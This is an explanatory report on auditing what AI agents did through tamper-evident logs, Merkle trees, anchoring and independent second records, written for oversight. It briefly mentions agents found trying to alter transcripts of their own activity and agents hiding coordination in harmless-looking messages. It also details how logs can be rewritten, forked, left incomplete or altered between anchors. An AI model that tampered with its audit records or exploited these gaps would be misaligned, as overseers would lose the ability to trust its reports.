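# Privacy-preserving auditing of AI agent activity under bandwidth constraints

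## What an audit of agent activity has to establish

Privacy-preserving auditing of AI agents means checking afterwards what an AI system did without giving the checker a full copy of its activity. An agent here is an AI system that acts through tools, for example by sending email, changing a database or booking a flight, rather than only answering in text. Eventually someone will need to know what a particular agent did, such as a client whose file went missing, a regulator, or the company that deployed the agent. For a small deployment inside one company, the best way to find out is probably to keep a log and read it. This works less well when the log is huge, the link to the reader is slow, or the log is full of other people's letters and files. For those cases, designers have proposed sending a digest, which is a short value or structure computed from the records, while the records stay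 where they are.

How much a digest can prove depends on which of several questions the auditor wants answered, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

### One run and its record

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) works through an invented teaching example in which a firm deploys a document agent. The agent may read one matter folder (the papers of a single case), summarise it and email documents. The firm is the operator, the organisation that runs the agent.

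The language model inside such an agent can only produce text, so it cannot send an email itself. A harness, which is ordinary software, passes the model its instructions and reads the reply. When the reply names a tool and its arguments, the harness executes the call and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next reply. Reading the folder is one turn of this loop and sending the email is another. Since every call passes through the harness, it is the natural place to write the log. *Hearsay* (2026), a study of sixteen deployed agent frameworks, describes how only the harness writes the record during a run, which leaves an outsider with nothing else to examine afterwards.

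The auditor is an outsider who checks later what the agent did and was not present when it happened. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes an auditing scheme to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that standardises Internet protocols. In this scheme, the auditor need not trust the agent at all, because the agent is what is being audited.

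On 4 March 2026, in Zhao's case, the agent sends an email with an attachment to someone outside the firm. Its log entry looks like this:

| Field | Value | Use to an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation identifier | tx-19 | Finding the same email in other systems' logs |
| Agent | doc-agent, version 2.4.1 | Knowing which software acted |
| Person | user:alvarez | Knowing on whose behalf |
| Tool | send_email | Knowing what kind of step this was |
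| Arguments | Recipient's address; a short fingerprint of the attached file | Checking what went to whom |
| Authorisation | Grant g-5531, from the firm's authorisation server | Looking up whether a person approved it |
| Time | 10:02:14 UTC | Putting events in order |

An action is one recorded step of an agent's activity. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) counts tool calls, external requests, file operations, database queries, approvals and handovers to other agents as actions that matter to an audit, and leaves out the model's internal states. It also requires the log to include each action's arguments. A log that records a database call but omits the query and the returned data covers the action, but nobody can reconstruct what happened from it.

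Draft standards still omit details an auditor needs to determine what an agent did. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft that an IETF working group has since adopted, requires every deployment to log at least the agent's identifier, the user or system it acts for, the resource, the action requested and the decision on it, a time and correlation identifier, the risk assessment behind the decision, and any later revocation with its cause. Zhao points out that this list leaves out the arguments that determine the action's effect. An auditor with only those fields would learn that the agent asked to send an email and that the server allowed it, but not who received it.

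A log can also omit context. Suppose a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second attempt. Nian and colleagues use this example to show that a log recording only the final send looks the same as the log of a clean run.

### Four questions

With the log in hand, an auditor may ask:

1. Has anyone changed this entry since the harness wrote it?
2. Did this action happen?
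3. Did this action *not* happen?
4. Does the record contain every action?

The first question is integrity, which means whether anyone has changed an entry since its fingerprint was published. If the firm published a fingerprint of entry tx-19 in March and the entry still matches it in June, nobody edited the entry in between, but it could have been false from the start.

Whether the action happened is what accountants call occurrence. For tx-19 the evidence is good, because three systems kept separate records. The authorisation server logged at 10:02:11 that the user approved a grant for this recipient and this file. The agent's entry follows three seconds later. At 10:02:15 the firm's mail gateway logged the delivery, with a fingerprint of the attachment that the gateway computed for itself and that matches the agent's. An invented entry would have had no delivery to match. (An outside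 auditor might still ask how independent a gateway is when the firm's own IT staff run it.)

It is harder to show that something never happened. A client may want the firm to show that the agent never sent a certain file to the press. No single log entry can show that, so the auditor has to search every record for the period, and finding nothing is strong evidence only if those records are complete. Two further emails in Zhao's case illustrate this. The firm's policy requires a grant, approved by a person, for each external email with an attachment. For tx-23, which went to a press address, the agent's log holds a confirmation from its own chat window but names no grant. The authorisation server's log, which is complete for the period, holds no grant either, so the email broke the policy. For tx-31, no surviving record holds a grant, but a storage migration destroyed the server's log for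 that hour, and a valid grant may have been lost with it. Zhao's verdict on tx-31 is therefore "undecidable".

The question about absence therefore depends on the last of the four, completeness, which means that the log holds every action in scope. Completeness is the most demanding because even a well-protected log contains nothing that points to an entry nobody wrote. When a vendor offers "tamper-proof logs", it is promising integrity, which a buyer may mistake for completeness.

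All four answers together would still not settle whether the agent complied with a policy or who was responsible, which is usually what an auditor wants to know in the end. Someone has to judge both from the record. A logged approval also does not show what the approver understood. Where several agents talk to one another, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) warns that they can embed coordination in messages that look just like harmless ones, even to an observer who sees all the traffic.

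### Who is asking for records

The case for keeping such records predates most agents now in use. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), written when agents sometimes struggled with simple tasks, set out three ways for society to see what agents were doing. Identifiers would show the other party to an interaction that an agent was involved, and perhaps which one. Real-time monitoring would let the company serving the agent catch and stop bad behaviour as it happened, without storing anything. Activity logs would keep certain inputs and outputs for investigators to use after an incident.

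Some harms become visible only after a long time, and an auditor who arrives then has only the logs to work from. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that screens, interviews and hires staff over a long period, where a bias might be visible only in the aggregate. Logs may therefore have to be kept long after the agent stops running. Chan and colleagues also note that more detailed logs are more useful, but cost more to keep, take more expertise to read and expose more about users. When they wrote, providers were already selling business customers access to models with no logging of inputs or outputs. The paper mostly proposes collecting less where the risk is low and restricting who can read which logs.

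Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems "technically allow for the automatic recording ..." over their lifetime. The full text, on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, lists three purposes for the logs: identifying situations where the system presents a risk or undergoes a substantial modification, monitoring it after it reaches the market, and monitoring its operation in use. It sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must show the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use or on the product it belongs to. The standards that might fill in the detail are late. According to Zhao, as of September 2026 the international standard on AI system logging was a final draft and its European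 counterpart was awaiting approval.

None of these requirements apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 12. That part now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the old date for Annex III as 2 August 2026, and FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives the old date for Annex I as 2 August 2027. Several drafts and blog posts still give August 2026, as did an April 2026 copy of the European Commission's FAQ, which was correct at the time. High-risk systems on the market before the new dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply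 by 2 August 2030.

### Twenty gigabytes a day

A fleet of 1,000 agents, each taking 10,000 actions a day (about one every nine seconds), would produce 10 million records a day. At 2,000 bytes a record, enough for the fields in the table, the arguments and a trimmed result, that is 20 GB a day.

This is not much traffic for a data centre. It averages about 1.9 megabits a second, less than a single high-definition video stream. Producing the records also takes little time. Nian and colleagues measured a median of 8.3 milliseconds to check an action before it runs and write a tamper-evident record of it, or roughly 83 seconds per agent per day at 10,000 actions. An operator whose agents and auditor are on the same fast network does not have a bandwidth problem.

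The problem appears where connections are slow or intermittent. A remote site with a link of 100 kilobits a second can send about 1.1 GB a day, so one day's records from the fleet would take more than eighteen days to send. A vehicle with one agent on board has only 20 MB to report, which a phone connection in a city handles easily, but the vehicle may spend hours out of coverage or share a satellite link with more urgent traffic. Edge devices, the sensors and controllers that process data where it is produced, sometimes run on low-power radio meant for a few short readings an hour. Kühlewind and Birkholz allow for these conditions in their draft, which calls for important records to be registered with an outside log before they leave the site, "or as soon as network conditions permit".

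Between organisations, bandwidth is usually sufficient, and the limit is what one company will agree to send another. The same draft describes a user who asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that they cannot cancel. To find out whose agent went wrong, somebody has to compare records from all three parties, and none of them wants to give its logs to the other two.

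Their reluctance is reasonable, because an action record holds what the user asked for, what the agent read and what it sent, and so can contain personal data, trade secrets and contractually confidential material. Chan and colleagues observed that if agents handle enough of a person's tasks, information about the agent is more or less information about the person. Even an identifier that links one workflow's records across several services lets those services link the user's activity. Some tools filter what they log, such as the logging module in Microsoft's *Audit and Compliance* guide, which strips secrets like passwords from each event's metadata. But this does little to protect a client whose letter the agent attached.

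Compression would make these records several times smaller but no more private. Dropping the arguments would help with both size and privacy, but the auditor could no longer tell from the log who received the email. The operator needs a way to commit to the full record now, show almost none of it, and later reveal a chosen part in a form that the auditor can check.

### Hashes, signatures, salts and commitments

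The basic tool is the cryptographic hash, a function that turns an input of any length into an output of fixed length. SHA-256, which produced the attachment fingerprints in Zhao's case, always gives 32 bytes, whether the input is one record or the whole day's 20 GB. Anyone who hashes the same input gets the same output, and changing a single character gives an output that looks unrelated. Finding a collision, meaning two different inputs with the same hash, is infeasible in practice. So is working back from the hash to the input, provided that the input was unpredictable.

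That proviso matters for logs because log entries are predictable. Suppose an operator publishes the hash of an email record that contains only a known sender, a recipient and a time to the second. A rival with a list of 50,000 plausible recipients can try each one with each of the 86,400 seconds in the day. That makes about 4.3 billion guesses, which one modern graphics card can test in seconds. When a guess produces the published hash, the rival learns who received the email and when.

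The operator can close this gap with a salt, a random value of, say, 16 bytes that it generates afresh for each record and hashes together with the record. The rival now also has to guess the salt, out of 2^128 possibilities, so the list of recipients no longer helps. Unlike a salt in password storage, which can be stored openly beside the hash, this salt has to stay secret until the operator shows the record.

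The signer uses a private key to compute a signature from the content, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly this content. It does not show that the content is true, because a harness can sign a false entry as easily as a correct one.

Salt and hash together give a commitment, a digest that its author publishes before an audit and that binds the author to a record without showing it. For a record *r* and a salt *s*, the operator computes

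*c* = H(*s* ‖ *r*),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining the two strings end to end. The operator publishes *c* and keeps *s* and *r*. If an auditor later asks about that record, the operator hands over *s* and *r*, and the auditor hashes them and compares the result with *c*. The operator cannot pass off a different record *r′* without finding a collision, so the commitment is binding. Until the operator opens it, *c* tells an outsider practically nothing about the content, so it is also hiding.

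The commitment *c* has to reach someone outside the operator's control early, ideally within minutes of the action. Otherwise, an operator who learns what the auditor will ask before publishing *c* can alter the record first and commit to the altered version. A commitment also doesn't ensure that the harness wrote an accurate record in the first place. Separate commitments for each record would still total 320 MB a day for the fleet of 1,000 agents, so most designs commit to many records at once.

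## Keeping the full log private and publishing a short seal

An operator can commit to a whole day of records with a single 32-byte hash and still open individual entries later. A seal can be a hash that the log's writer computes over its own entries, or a checksum or signature over the log.

This design keeps every record, so nobody has to predict what an auditor will need. An investigator who learns two years later that one email mattered can still look up the recipient, the attachment and the approval. The fleet of 1,000 agents, which produces 20 GB of records a day, would send 32 bytes a day for a daily hash, or 46 KB a day for a hash every minute. The remote site's 100-kilobit link would carry the larger amount in under four seconds. Outsiders who see the hashes learn practically nothing about the content, and the cryptography is decades old and runs on any laptop.

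### A chain of three actions

The simplest way to seal a log is a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Suppose a document agent reads a folder (*r*₁), writes a summary (*r*₂) and emails the summary to someone outside the firm (*r*₃), and that each record includes its own salt. The harness computes

*h*₁ = H(0 ‖ *r*₁)

*h*₂ = H(*h*₁ ‖ *r*₂)

*h*₃ = H(*h*₂ ‖ *r*₃)

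where 0 is a block of zeros that gives the first entry something to follow. The last hash depends on all three records and on their order. What an auditor can detect later depends on whether someone sent *h*₃ out of the building on the day:

| Edit to the log | Auditor has only the log | Auditor also received *h*₃ on the day |
|---|---|---|
| Change a word in *r*₂ | Caught, because *h*₂ no longer fits | Caught |
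| Delete *r*₂ | Caught, because *h*₃ does not follow from *h*₁ | Caught |
| Swap *r*₁ and *r*₂ | Caught, because neither hash fits | Caught |
| Delete *r*₃ | Missed, because *h*₁ and *h*₂ still fit | Caught, because the chain ends too early |
| Change *r*₂, then recompute *h*₂ and *h*₃ | Missed, because everything fits | Caught, because the new *h*₃ is different |

The last row matters most because anyone who controls the log can do this. One machine could recompute the fleet's whole day in about a minute. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that logs every decision on an agent's tool calls in such a chain. Someone with full access to its database could rewrite the entire table, and only a copy of the latest hash stored elsewhere would reveal the change.

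Chains also make it slow to check one entry, because the auditor has to recompute every later link to get from that entry to the published hash. The operator can keep the later records private by chaining hashes of the records, but the auditor still needs a hash for each later entry. A randomly chosen entry in the fleet's daily log has about 5 million entries after it on average, so checking a single email requires sending 160 MB of hashes, which takes three and a half hours on the slow link.

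### Eight entries in a tree

A Merkle tree solves this problem by hashing entries in pairs, then the resulting hashes in pairs, until one hash is left. With eight entries it looks like this:

```
                     root
              /                \
          N1-4                  N5-8
         /    \                /    \
     N1-2      N3-4        N5-6      N7-8
     /  \      /  \        /  \      /  \
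    L1  L2    L3  L4      L5  L6    L7  L8
```

Each leaf is the salted hash of one record, so L3 = H(0x00 ‖ *s*₃ ‖ *r*₃). Each inner node is the hash of the two nodes below it, so N3-4 = H(0x01 ‖ L3 ‖ L4). The first byte distinguishes leaves from inner nodes. Without it, an operator could pass off the two hashes under an inner node as a record.

Suppose the operator has published the root and an auditor asks to see entry 3. The operator sends the record, its salt, its position and three hashes: L4, N1-2 and N5-8. These three hashes are the inclusion proof. The auditor then

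1. hashes the salt and the record to get L3,
2. hashes L3 with L4 to get N3-4,
3. hashes N1-2 with N3-4 to get N1-4,
4. hashes N1-4 with N5-8 and compares the result with the published root.

If the computed root matches the published one, the record was in the log when the operator published the root, because a different record would produce the same root only through a hash collision. The auditor learns practically nothing about the other seven records.

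Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. The fleet's 10 million daily entries fall between 2²³ (about 8.4 million) and 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million), so the tree has 24 levels above its leaves, and an inclusion proof is 24 hashes, or 768 bytes. Opening one entry means sending this proof with the 2,000-byte record and its salt, which total less than 3 KB.

### Showing that the log has only grown

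An inclusion proof ties an entry to one root. If the operator publishes a new root every hour, the auditor also needs to know that the three o'clock log still contains the two o'clock log unchanged. Otherwise the operator could alter earlier entries undetected and publish a root for the altered log.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) showed how to prove this without sending the log. In its example, one root covers the first three entries and a later root covers seven. In the notation above, the logger sends five hashes: N1-2, L3, L4, N5-6 and L7. The auditor combines N1-2 and L3, using a fixed placeholder for empty positions, which should give the old root. Combining all five should give the new root. If both match, the first three entries are identical in both logs, and the auditor has not read any of the seven records. This is called a consistency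 proof, or an incremental proof in the paper. In the slightly more compact form that later public logs use, a proof for a log of 10 million entries needs at most 25 hashes, or 800 bytes.

For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach estimate that a proof that a random event is in the log would take 800 MB with a classic hash chain and 3 KB with their tree.

But somebody has to ask for these proofs. An operator who knows that nobody will check a particular root can tamper freely with whatever that root covers. Crosby and Wallach therefore have the systems that submit events pass each new root to auditors immediately. Some auditor must check every root, and at least one auditor must be honest. The auditors must also compare roots with one another, because an operator could fork the log, which means keeping two versions, showing one to the regulator and the other to the client, and giving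 each of them valid proofs.

Auditors can catch a fork more easily if the operator has to publish each root in one place that everybody can see and the operator cannot change. The published copy is called an anchor. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, argues for anchors partly because of an incident that year in which investigators found agents trying to alter the transcripts of their own activity. He notes that an anchor proves only that a record existed in this form by the time it was anchored. It does not show how much earlier the record was created, and two anchors may appear in a different order from the events they record, since one submission may have waited longer in a queue.

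### Three older systems

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) considers a machine that keeps a log, might be captured by an attacker, and communicates with a trusted machine only occasionally. An electronic wallet is one example. Because the machine lacks a fast, reliable, permanent link over which to send each entry as it is written, it has to protect the entries on its own until the next contact.

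It does this with a key that changes after every entry. The two machines first share a secret, *A*₀. For entry *j*, the logging machine adds the entry to a hash chain and computes a keyed checksum of the chain with *A*ⱼ. It then hashes the current key to get the next one, *A*ⱼ₊₁ = H(*A*ⱼ), and erases the old key. An attacker who takes over after entry 500 finds only the key for entry 501 and cannot compute earlier keys from it, so he can delete old entries but cannot forge replacements. The trusted machine can recompute every key from *A*₀ and detects the damage at the next contact. Each entry also has its own encryption key, derived from *A*ⱼ, so the trusted machine can show a reader some entries and not others.

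The scheme doesn't protect entries written after the takeover, because the attacker then controls what the machine writes. Schneier and Kelsey treated the frequency of contact as adjustable, with more contact where they expected more frequent attacks. They also worked out how little a machine could send. In a version for voice lines, someone registers a new log by reading about 22 digits over the phone. They mentioned "mobile computing agents", programs that run on other people's computers, as a possible use.

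Their scheme assumes the logging machine is honest until somebody captures it. Crosby and Wallach treated the logger as untrustworthy from the start, which is closer to how an auditor who suspects the operator would see it. Their prototype recorded 1,750 events a second on one processor core, about fifteen times the fleet's average of 116 events a second.

Certificate Transparency then put the idea into everyday use. It is a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Nordberg (2014) pointed out in *Auditable logs?*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, that the system uses Merkle trees as Crosby and Wallach described them. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) reports that it now protects billions of certificates.

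This is good evidence that the mathematics works at scale, but private agent logs are harder to check than certificate logs. Certificates are public, so the owner of a website can search the logs for certificates they never requested. Nobody outside the firm can search a private log of agent actions this way, so a false entry can go unnoticed until somebody asks to open it.

### Agent Flight Recorder

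Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combined these parts into a recorder for AI agents and measured what each part costs. Their recorder intercepts every tool call and stores it as an event with eight fields. For an email with an attachment, the fields might hold the following:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Intent | The call that the model proposed, with recipient and file |
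| Policy evaluation | The rule that checked the call, its version and the verdict |
| Human approval | Who approved, when, and the prompt they saw |
| Execution | The call that the software actually sent to the mail tool |
| Effects | The mail server's reply |
| Context provenance | Hashes of the documents the agent had read, and whether this was a test or a live system |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent's and the tool's software |
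| Delegation provenance | Which other agent asked for the email, and with what authority |

The proposed call and the executed call are separate fields, so an auditor can see whether anything changed between them. The model's written reasoning is deliberately left out because its form varies between providers, it may contain private or proprietary material, and some providers' contracts may forbid logging it.

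The recorder encrypts this full event, the payload, and stores it on the operator's side. Only a small record goes into the hash chain and the tree. It contains the payload's hash, a sequence number, the previous record's hash and a few readable details, such as the tool's name and the time, which already reveal some information. The published design does not salt the payload hash, so short and predictable payloads would need a salt. The recorder writes everything in a binary format with fixed rules for order and numbers, because two programs that spaced the same event differently would get different hashes.

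After every *N* events the recorder closes an epoch. It builds a Merkle tree over the epoch's records, with root *M*ₜ, and links it to the epoch before:

*R*ₜ = H(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁)

The operator anchors only *R*ₜ and a pointer to the previous root. If someone later removes a whole epoch, the next root no longer follows from any remaining root. To check one event in an epoch of 100, an auditor needs seven hashes for the tree and one for *R*ₜ₋₁, a total of 256 bytes.

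To open single events, the operator uses a hierarchy of keys. A master secret gives each epoch a key *K*ₜ, and *K*ₜ gives each event *i* in the epoch its own key:

*K*ₜ = HKDF(master, epoch *t*)

*k*ₜ,ᵢ = HKDF(*K*ₜ, event *i*)

HKDF is a standard function for deriving keys, and nobody can feasibly run it backwards. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys, decrypts those three payloads and checks that they match the hashes in the tree. The auditor cannot use these keys to decrypt the other 997 payloads.

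This protection holds only while the operator chooses what to hand over. If a court orders the operator to surrender *K*ₜ, whoever receives it can derive every event key in that epoch. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe the scheme as suitable for cooperative audits but not for compelled disclosure. Shorter epochs would limit the damage from one leaked epoch key but would require more anchors.

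#### Choosing an anchor

Bindschaedler and colleagues compare five places to put the root:

| Anchor | Whom or what the auditor has to trust | Who can check | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The operator | The operator | Zero |
| Signed digest | The holder of the signing key | Anyone with the public key | Negligible |
| Transparency log, a public append-only log | The log's operator | Anyone with the proof | Low |
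| Timestamping authority, which signs a hash together with the time | The authority | Anyone with its certificate | Low |
| Public blockchain | That the chain keeps running | Anyone with the proof | Medium |

For internal audits, they consider a hash chain on write-once storage good enough. A transparency log or a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler when two parties have agreed on an auditor in advance. They recommend a blockchain for disputes between organisations that never agreed on a neutral party, because it is the only option on the list that doesn't require such an agreement.

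That advantage seems smaller than it sounds. The operator still has to publish, outside the blockchain, which account belongs to the recorder, for example in a signed statement. It also has to give the other side the payload and the proof, since the blockchain stores neither. Two companies that can settle those points in a contract could also name a timestamping authority there. *Mandato* (2026), a design for checking agents' actions against signed mandates, takes a similar approach. It periodically sends a Merkle root to a timestamping authority, and it aims to use authorities with a special status under EU law, whose timestamps carry a legal presumption of integrity.

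#### What the tests found

The prototype is about 1,500 lines of Python. Bindschaedler and colleagues fed it synthetic agent activity of up to 10,000 tool calls and added one layer at a time. They then tampered with a 10,000-event log at ten positions, including the last two, and checked which configurations noticed:

| Configuration | Median time per event | Bytes per event | Edits and deletions caught | Reorderings caught | Forks caught |
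|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 20.3 µs | 272 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Eight-field events | 6.0 µs | 476 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With hash chain | 48.2 µs | 477 | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| With Merkle tree | 48.8 µs | 512 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| With anchoring | 47.6 µs | 512 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

No configuration produced a false alarm. The abstract presents the 48 microseconds and 512 bytes as what the recorder adds, but they are totals. The full recorder takes about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes more than the plain log. Even the total time is tiny, roughly half a second of computing per agent per day at 10,000 actions. Closing an epoch takes longer, around 30 milliseconds, but happens only once every 100 events.

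The chain on its own missed changes to the last event because no later event includes that event's hash. The tree caught these changes because the verifier could compare the event with the leaf hash recorded when the epoch closed. Every configuration without an anchor missed every fork, since both branches are valid logs.

The 100% figures mostly confirm that the code is correct, because a changed record always has a different hash. They come from one scripted run, with tampering that the researchers injected themselves. They do not cover an intruder who controls the recorder while it is writing. If an intruder cuts off the end of a log, the verifier needs a copy from another machine to detect this. A check on real traces used 38 events from a coding agent and measured only speed and storage.

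They estimated the cost of anchoring by sending 100 transactions to a test version of a layer-2 network, a cheaper network that settles its accounts on the Ethereum blockchain. At the fees they assumed, anchoring 100,000 events in epochs of 100 would cost $2.30 on the layer-2 network and $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

At $2.30 per 100,000 events, the fleet would pay about $230 a day. But the fleet produces 100 events in less than a second, and hardly anyone needs anchors that often. One shared anchor a minute would cost about $3.30 a day. A single agent on its own would publish anchors too rarely. At 10,000 actions a day, it takes more than 14 minutes to fill an epoch of 100, and an intruder can rewrite those entries until the anchor is published.

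The structured events also made searching much easier. When the researchers looked for checks by one safety rule, a text search of the plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search by field returned only the correct one. This benefit comes from the eight fields, so an operator could get it without any cryptography.

#### What the recorder leaves open

Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal, and Zhao proves that no seal on the submitted entries can make up for actions that bypass the recorder.

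Auditing also depends on the operator keeping the encrypted payloads. If the operator loses them, or claims to have lost them, the anchor still shows that a log existed, but nobody can read the log. An operator can also delay anchoring to gain time to alter the log, and only an outsider who watches for late anchors would notice.

For agents on a poor connection, the largest weakness is probably the time between anchors. The agent keeps working when the recorder cannot reach the blockchain, so a vehicle that spends six hours out of coverage has six hours of log that an intruder could rewrite and rechain before the next contact. Schneier and Kelsey's changing key would prevent an intruder who arrives in the fifth hour from forging entries from the first four. It would not stop a dishonest operator who kept a copy of the first key. The changing key would be easy to combine with anchoring, but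 the published recorder does not include it.

### Two draft formats and a recorder for personal computers

Several people have proposed simpler versions of the same idea. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, and Stone (2026), in *AIVS*, each submitted a log format to the IETF. Zhang's *Right to History* comes with PunkGo, a recorder for agents on a person's own machine. They differ in what they seal:

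| Design | What each entry's hash covers | Proof for a single action | Outside anchor | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Audit Trail | The whole record | None; the auditor needs the session's chain | Optional | Individual draft, expires 19 February 2027 |
| AIVS | Seven fields, without inputs or outputs | None; the auditor needs the session's chain | None built in | Individual draft, expires 8 March 2027 |
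| PunkGo | The whole event | 448 bytes at 10,000 entries | Not yet | Open-source prototype |

Anyone can submit an individual draft to the IETF, and it lapses after six months unless the author renews it. The IETF's pages list Sharif's and Stone's drafts without a publication stream, so neither is a standard or has the IETF's endorsement, despite the word "Standard" in both titles.

#### Agent Audit Trail

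In Sharif's format, each record contains the hash of the complete previous record, and the last record of a session contains a hash over the whole sequence. The operator can store this final hash elsewhere or have it timestamped. The records never contain raw inputs or outputs, only hashes of them, so an operator who wants to show an auditor the text of an email must keep that text in a separate system.

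The August 2026 revision adds a rule that if a policy check refuses an action, the record must exist before the action would have run. High-risk systems need such a record before any action that changes something outside the agent. Sharif argues that a log written afterwards shows what happened, but not that any check could have stopped it.

The rule is sensible, but the format cannot enforce it, because the writer fills in the field for whether a record came before or after the action. A timestamp from an outside authority would help if the auditor also had an independent time for the action. These timestamps are optional, and Sharif estimates that obtaining each one takes 50 to 200 milliseconds. The draft concedes that an agent that writes its own records could leave some out.

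#### AIVS

Stone's format packs a session's log, a signature, the public key and a small checking program into one file that a recipient can verify offline. The hash of each entry covers the tool's name, the time, the cost and four other fields, but leaves out the inputs, the outputs and any error message. The file therefore does not provide the proof Stone promises in the draft, that every action is "accounted for and unmodified".

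An email's inputs include the recipient's address, which someone could later replace without invalidating any hash or signature. They could also replace the stored JavaScript code that an agent ran, although the draft describes that code as cryptographic proof of exactly what ran. Stone left these fields out on purpose, so that operators can shorten outputs and remove passwords without breaking the chain. Including a salted hash of the cleaned-up inputs would have allowed most of these edits while still revealing that an address had been changed.

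A second gap in the checking procedure is that no listed step recomputes the overall hash from the entries. The recipient checks each entry against the one before it, then checks the signature against the overall hash in the signature file. A program that followed only these steps would accept a completely different log alongside a genuine signature, as long as the new log was consistent with itself.

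The draft also lists "completeness" among the things it proves, but defines it as nobody having inserted or deleted entries in the chain, which is integrity. In the section on limits, Stone acknowledges that an agent that controls its own logging can build a false but consistent chain from the start, and recommends a separate logging process where the stakes are high.

For narrow links, the draft defines a smaller message, AIVS-Micro, which records one scan of one web page. It contains the page's address, a hash of the page, the time, a hash of the scanning software, a label for where the scan ran, and a signature. The draft puts its size at about 200 bytes, but with the field names and encodings the draft prescribes, it comes to about 390 bytes even for a short web address. That is small enough for occasional page checks, but at one message per action the fleet would send 3.9 GB a day, because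 separate signatures do not combine into one short value the way hashes in a tree do.

#### PunkGo

Zhang argues that people have a right to a verifiable history of what agents did on their own computers. PunkGo sits between the agents and a log that uses Certificate Transparency's tree format, and it produces inclusion and consistency proofs. In tests, a changed entry failed verification, and a separate program verified all ten sample proofs.

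PunkGo handles around 400 actions a second, but the prototype slows down as the log grows because it loads every stored hash whenever it adds an entry or builds a proof. A test with 100,000 entries proved impractical. A single agent taking 10,000 actions a day would reach that size in ten days. Zhang calls this a fixable engineering problem, which seems right, since the proofs stay short.

*Right to History* also promises completeness in a narrow sense. PunkGo records every action an agent submits if the agent has permission and enough budget, which limits how much it can do. It does not record refused actions. When Zhang submitted 15 permitted actions and 5 forbidden ones, the log contained 15 entries, so an auditor would not learn that the agent had tried the other five.

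The agent, not PunkGo, runs the commands and reports the results. PunkGo checks the format of each report but not whether it is true.

The owner of the computer can also stop PunkGo, edit the database and rebuild the tree. Zhang excludes this case, which is reasonable for owners monitoring their own agents. But a client or regulator who suspects the owner would need roots stored outside the machine. PunkGo can export signed roots but does not yet publish them.

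## Records written by a party other than the operator

Even anchoring each log entry within a second cannot restore an email that the harness left out of the log or correct a failed test that it recorded as a pass. Several researchers have concluded that an audit also needs a second record of the same actions, kept by a party outside the operator's control.

### Two histories with the same log

Zhao gives a short proof that the operator's log is not enough. The claim under audit is that every email the agent sent had a valid grant from the authorisation server. An auditor applies a rule to the available records and returns one of three verdicts: supported, contradicted or undecidable. The rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

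Now compare two possible histories of the same month:

| | History 1 | History 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Emails the agent sent | a, b | a, b, c |
| Emails with a valid grant | a, b | a, b |
| Is the claim true? | Yes | No |
| Entries in the agent's own log | a, b | a, b |
| Entries in the mail gateway's log | a, b | a, b, c |

In History 2, the harness left out email c. The agent's log is identical in both histories, including the hashes and signatures, because the harness computed them over the same two entries. A rule that uses only this log must therefore return the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong in History 2 and "contradicted" would be wrong in History 1, so a sound rule has to return "undecidable".

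The same argument applies to any log that the operator writes alone. If a history is compliant except for one unauthorised email that the harness omits, its log is the same as that of a fully compliant history, so no sound rule based only on this log can certify compliance. Anchors and outside timestamps don't help, since they cover the same entries.

A second party's record must be complete to show that an operator complied, but an incomplete one can still prove a violation. For example, if the gateway logged an email from the agent and a complete grant log holds no grant for it, the claim that every email had a grant is false, no matter which other records are missing.

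Zhao's proof assumes the following:

- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, may leave actions out of its records but never invents one.
- An independent writer accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party cannot alter or forge those records.
- If the authorisation server logs an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave that approval.
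- A complete record holds every event of its kind in the period.

The assumption that operators never invent actions favors them, and dropping it would only add histories that fit the same log. The assumption that writers are independent is harder to meet, especially when the firm's own IT staff run the gateway.

Soundness is also a strict standard because it allows no errors. An auditor who had inspected the harness's code and knew that this exact code had run might reasonably dismiss History 2. Zhao allows for this by calling a second record "one way" to rule out unrecorded actions. But an outsider usually can't tell which code ran on the operator's machine, so a second record is often more practical. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what records of decisions must preserve, uses the same result to distinguish a faithful record from compliant conduct.

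### The fourth email

At the end of Zhao's invented case, the agent's log for March contains three external emails with attachments, and every hash and signature in the log is valid. The mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, recorded four such emails from the agent's account.

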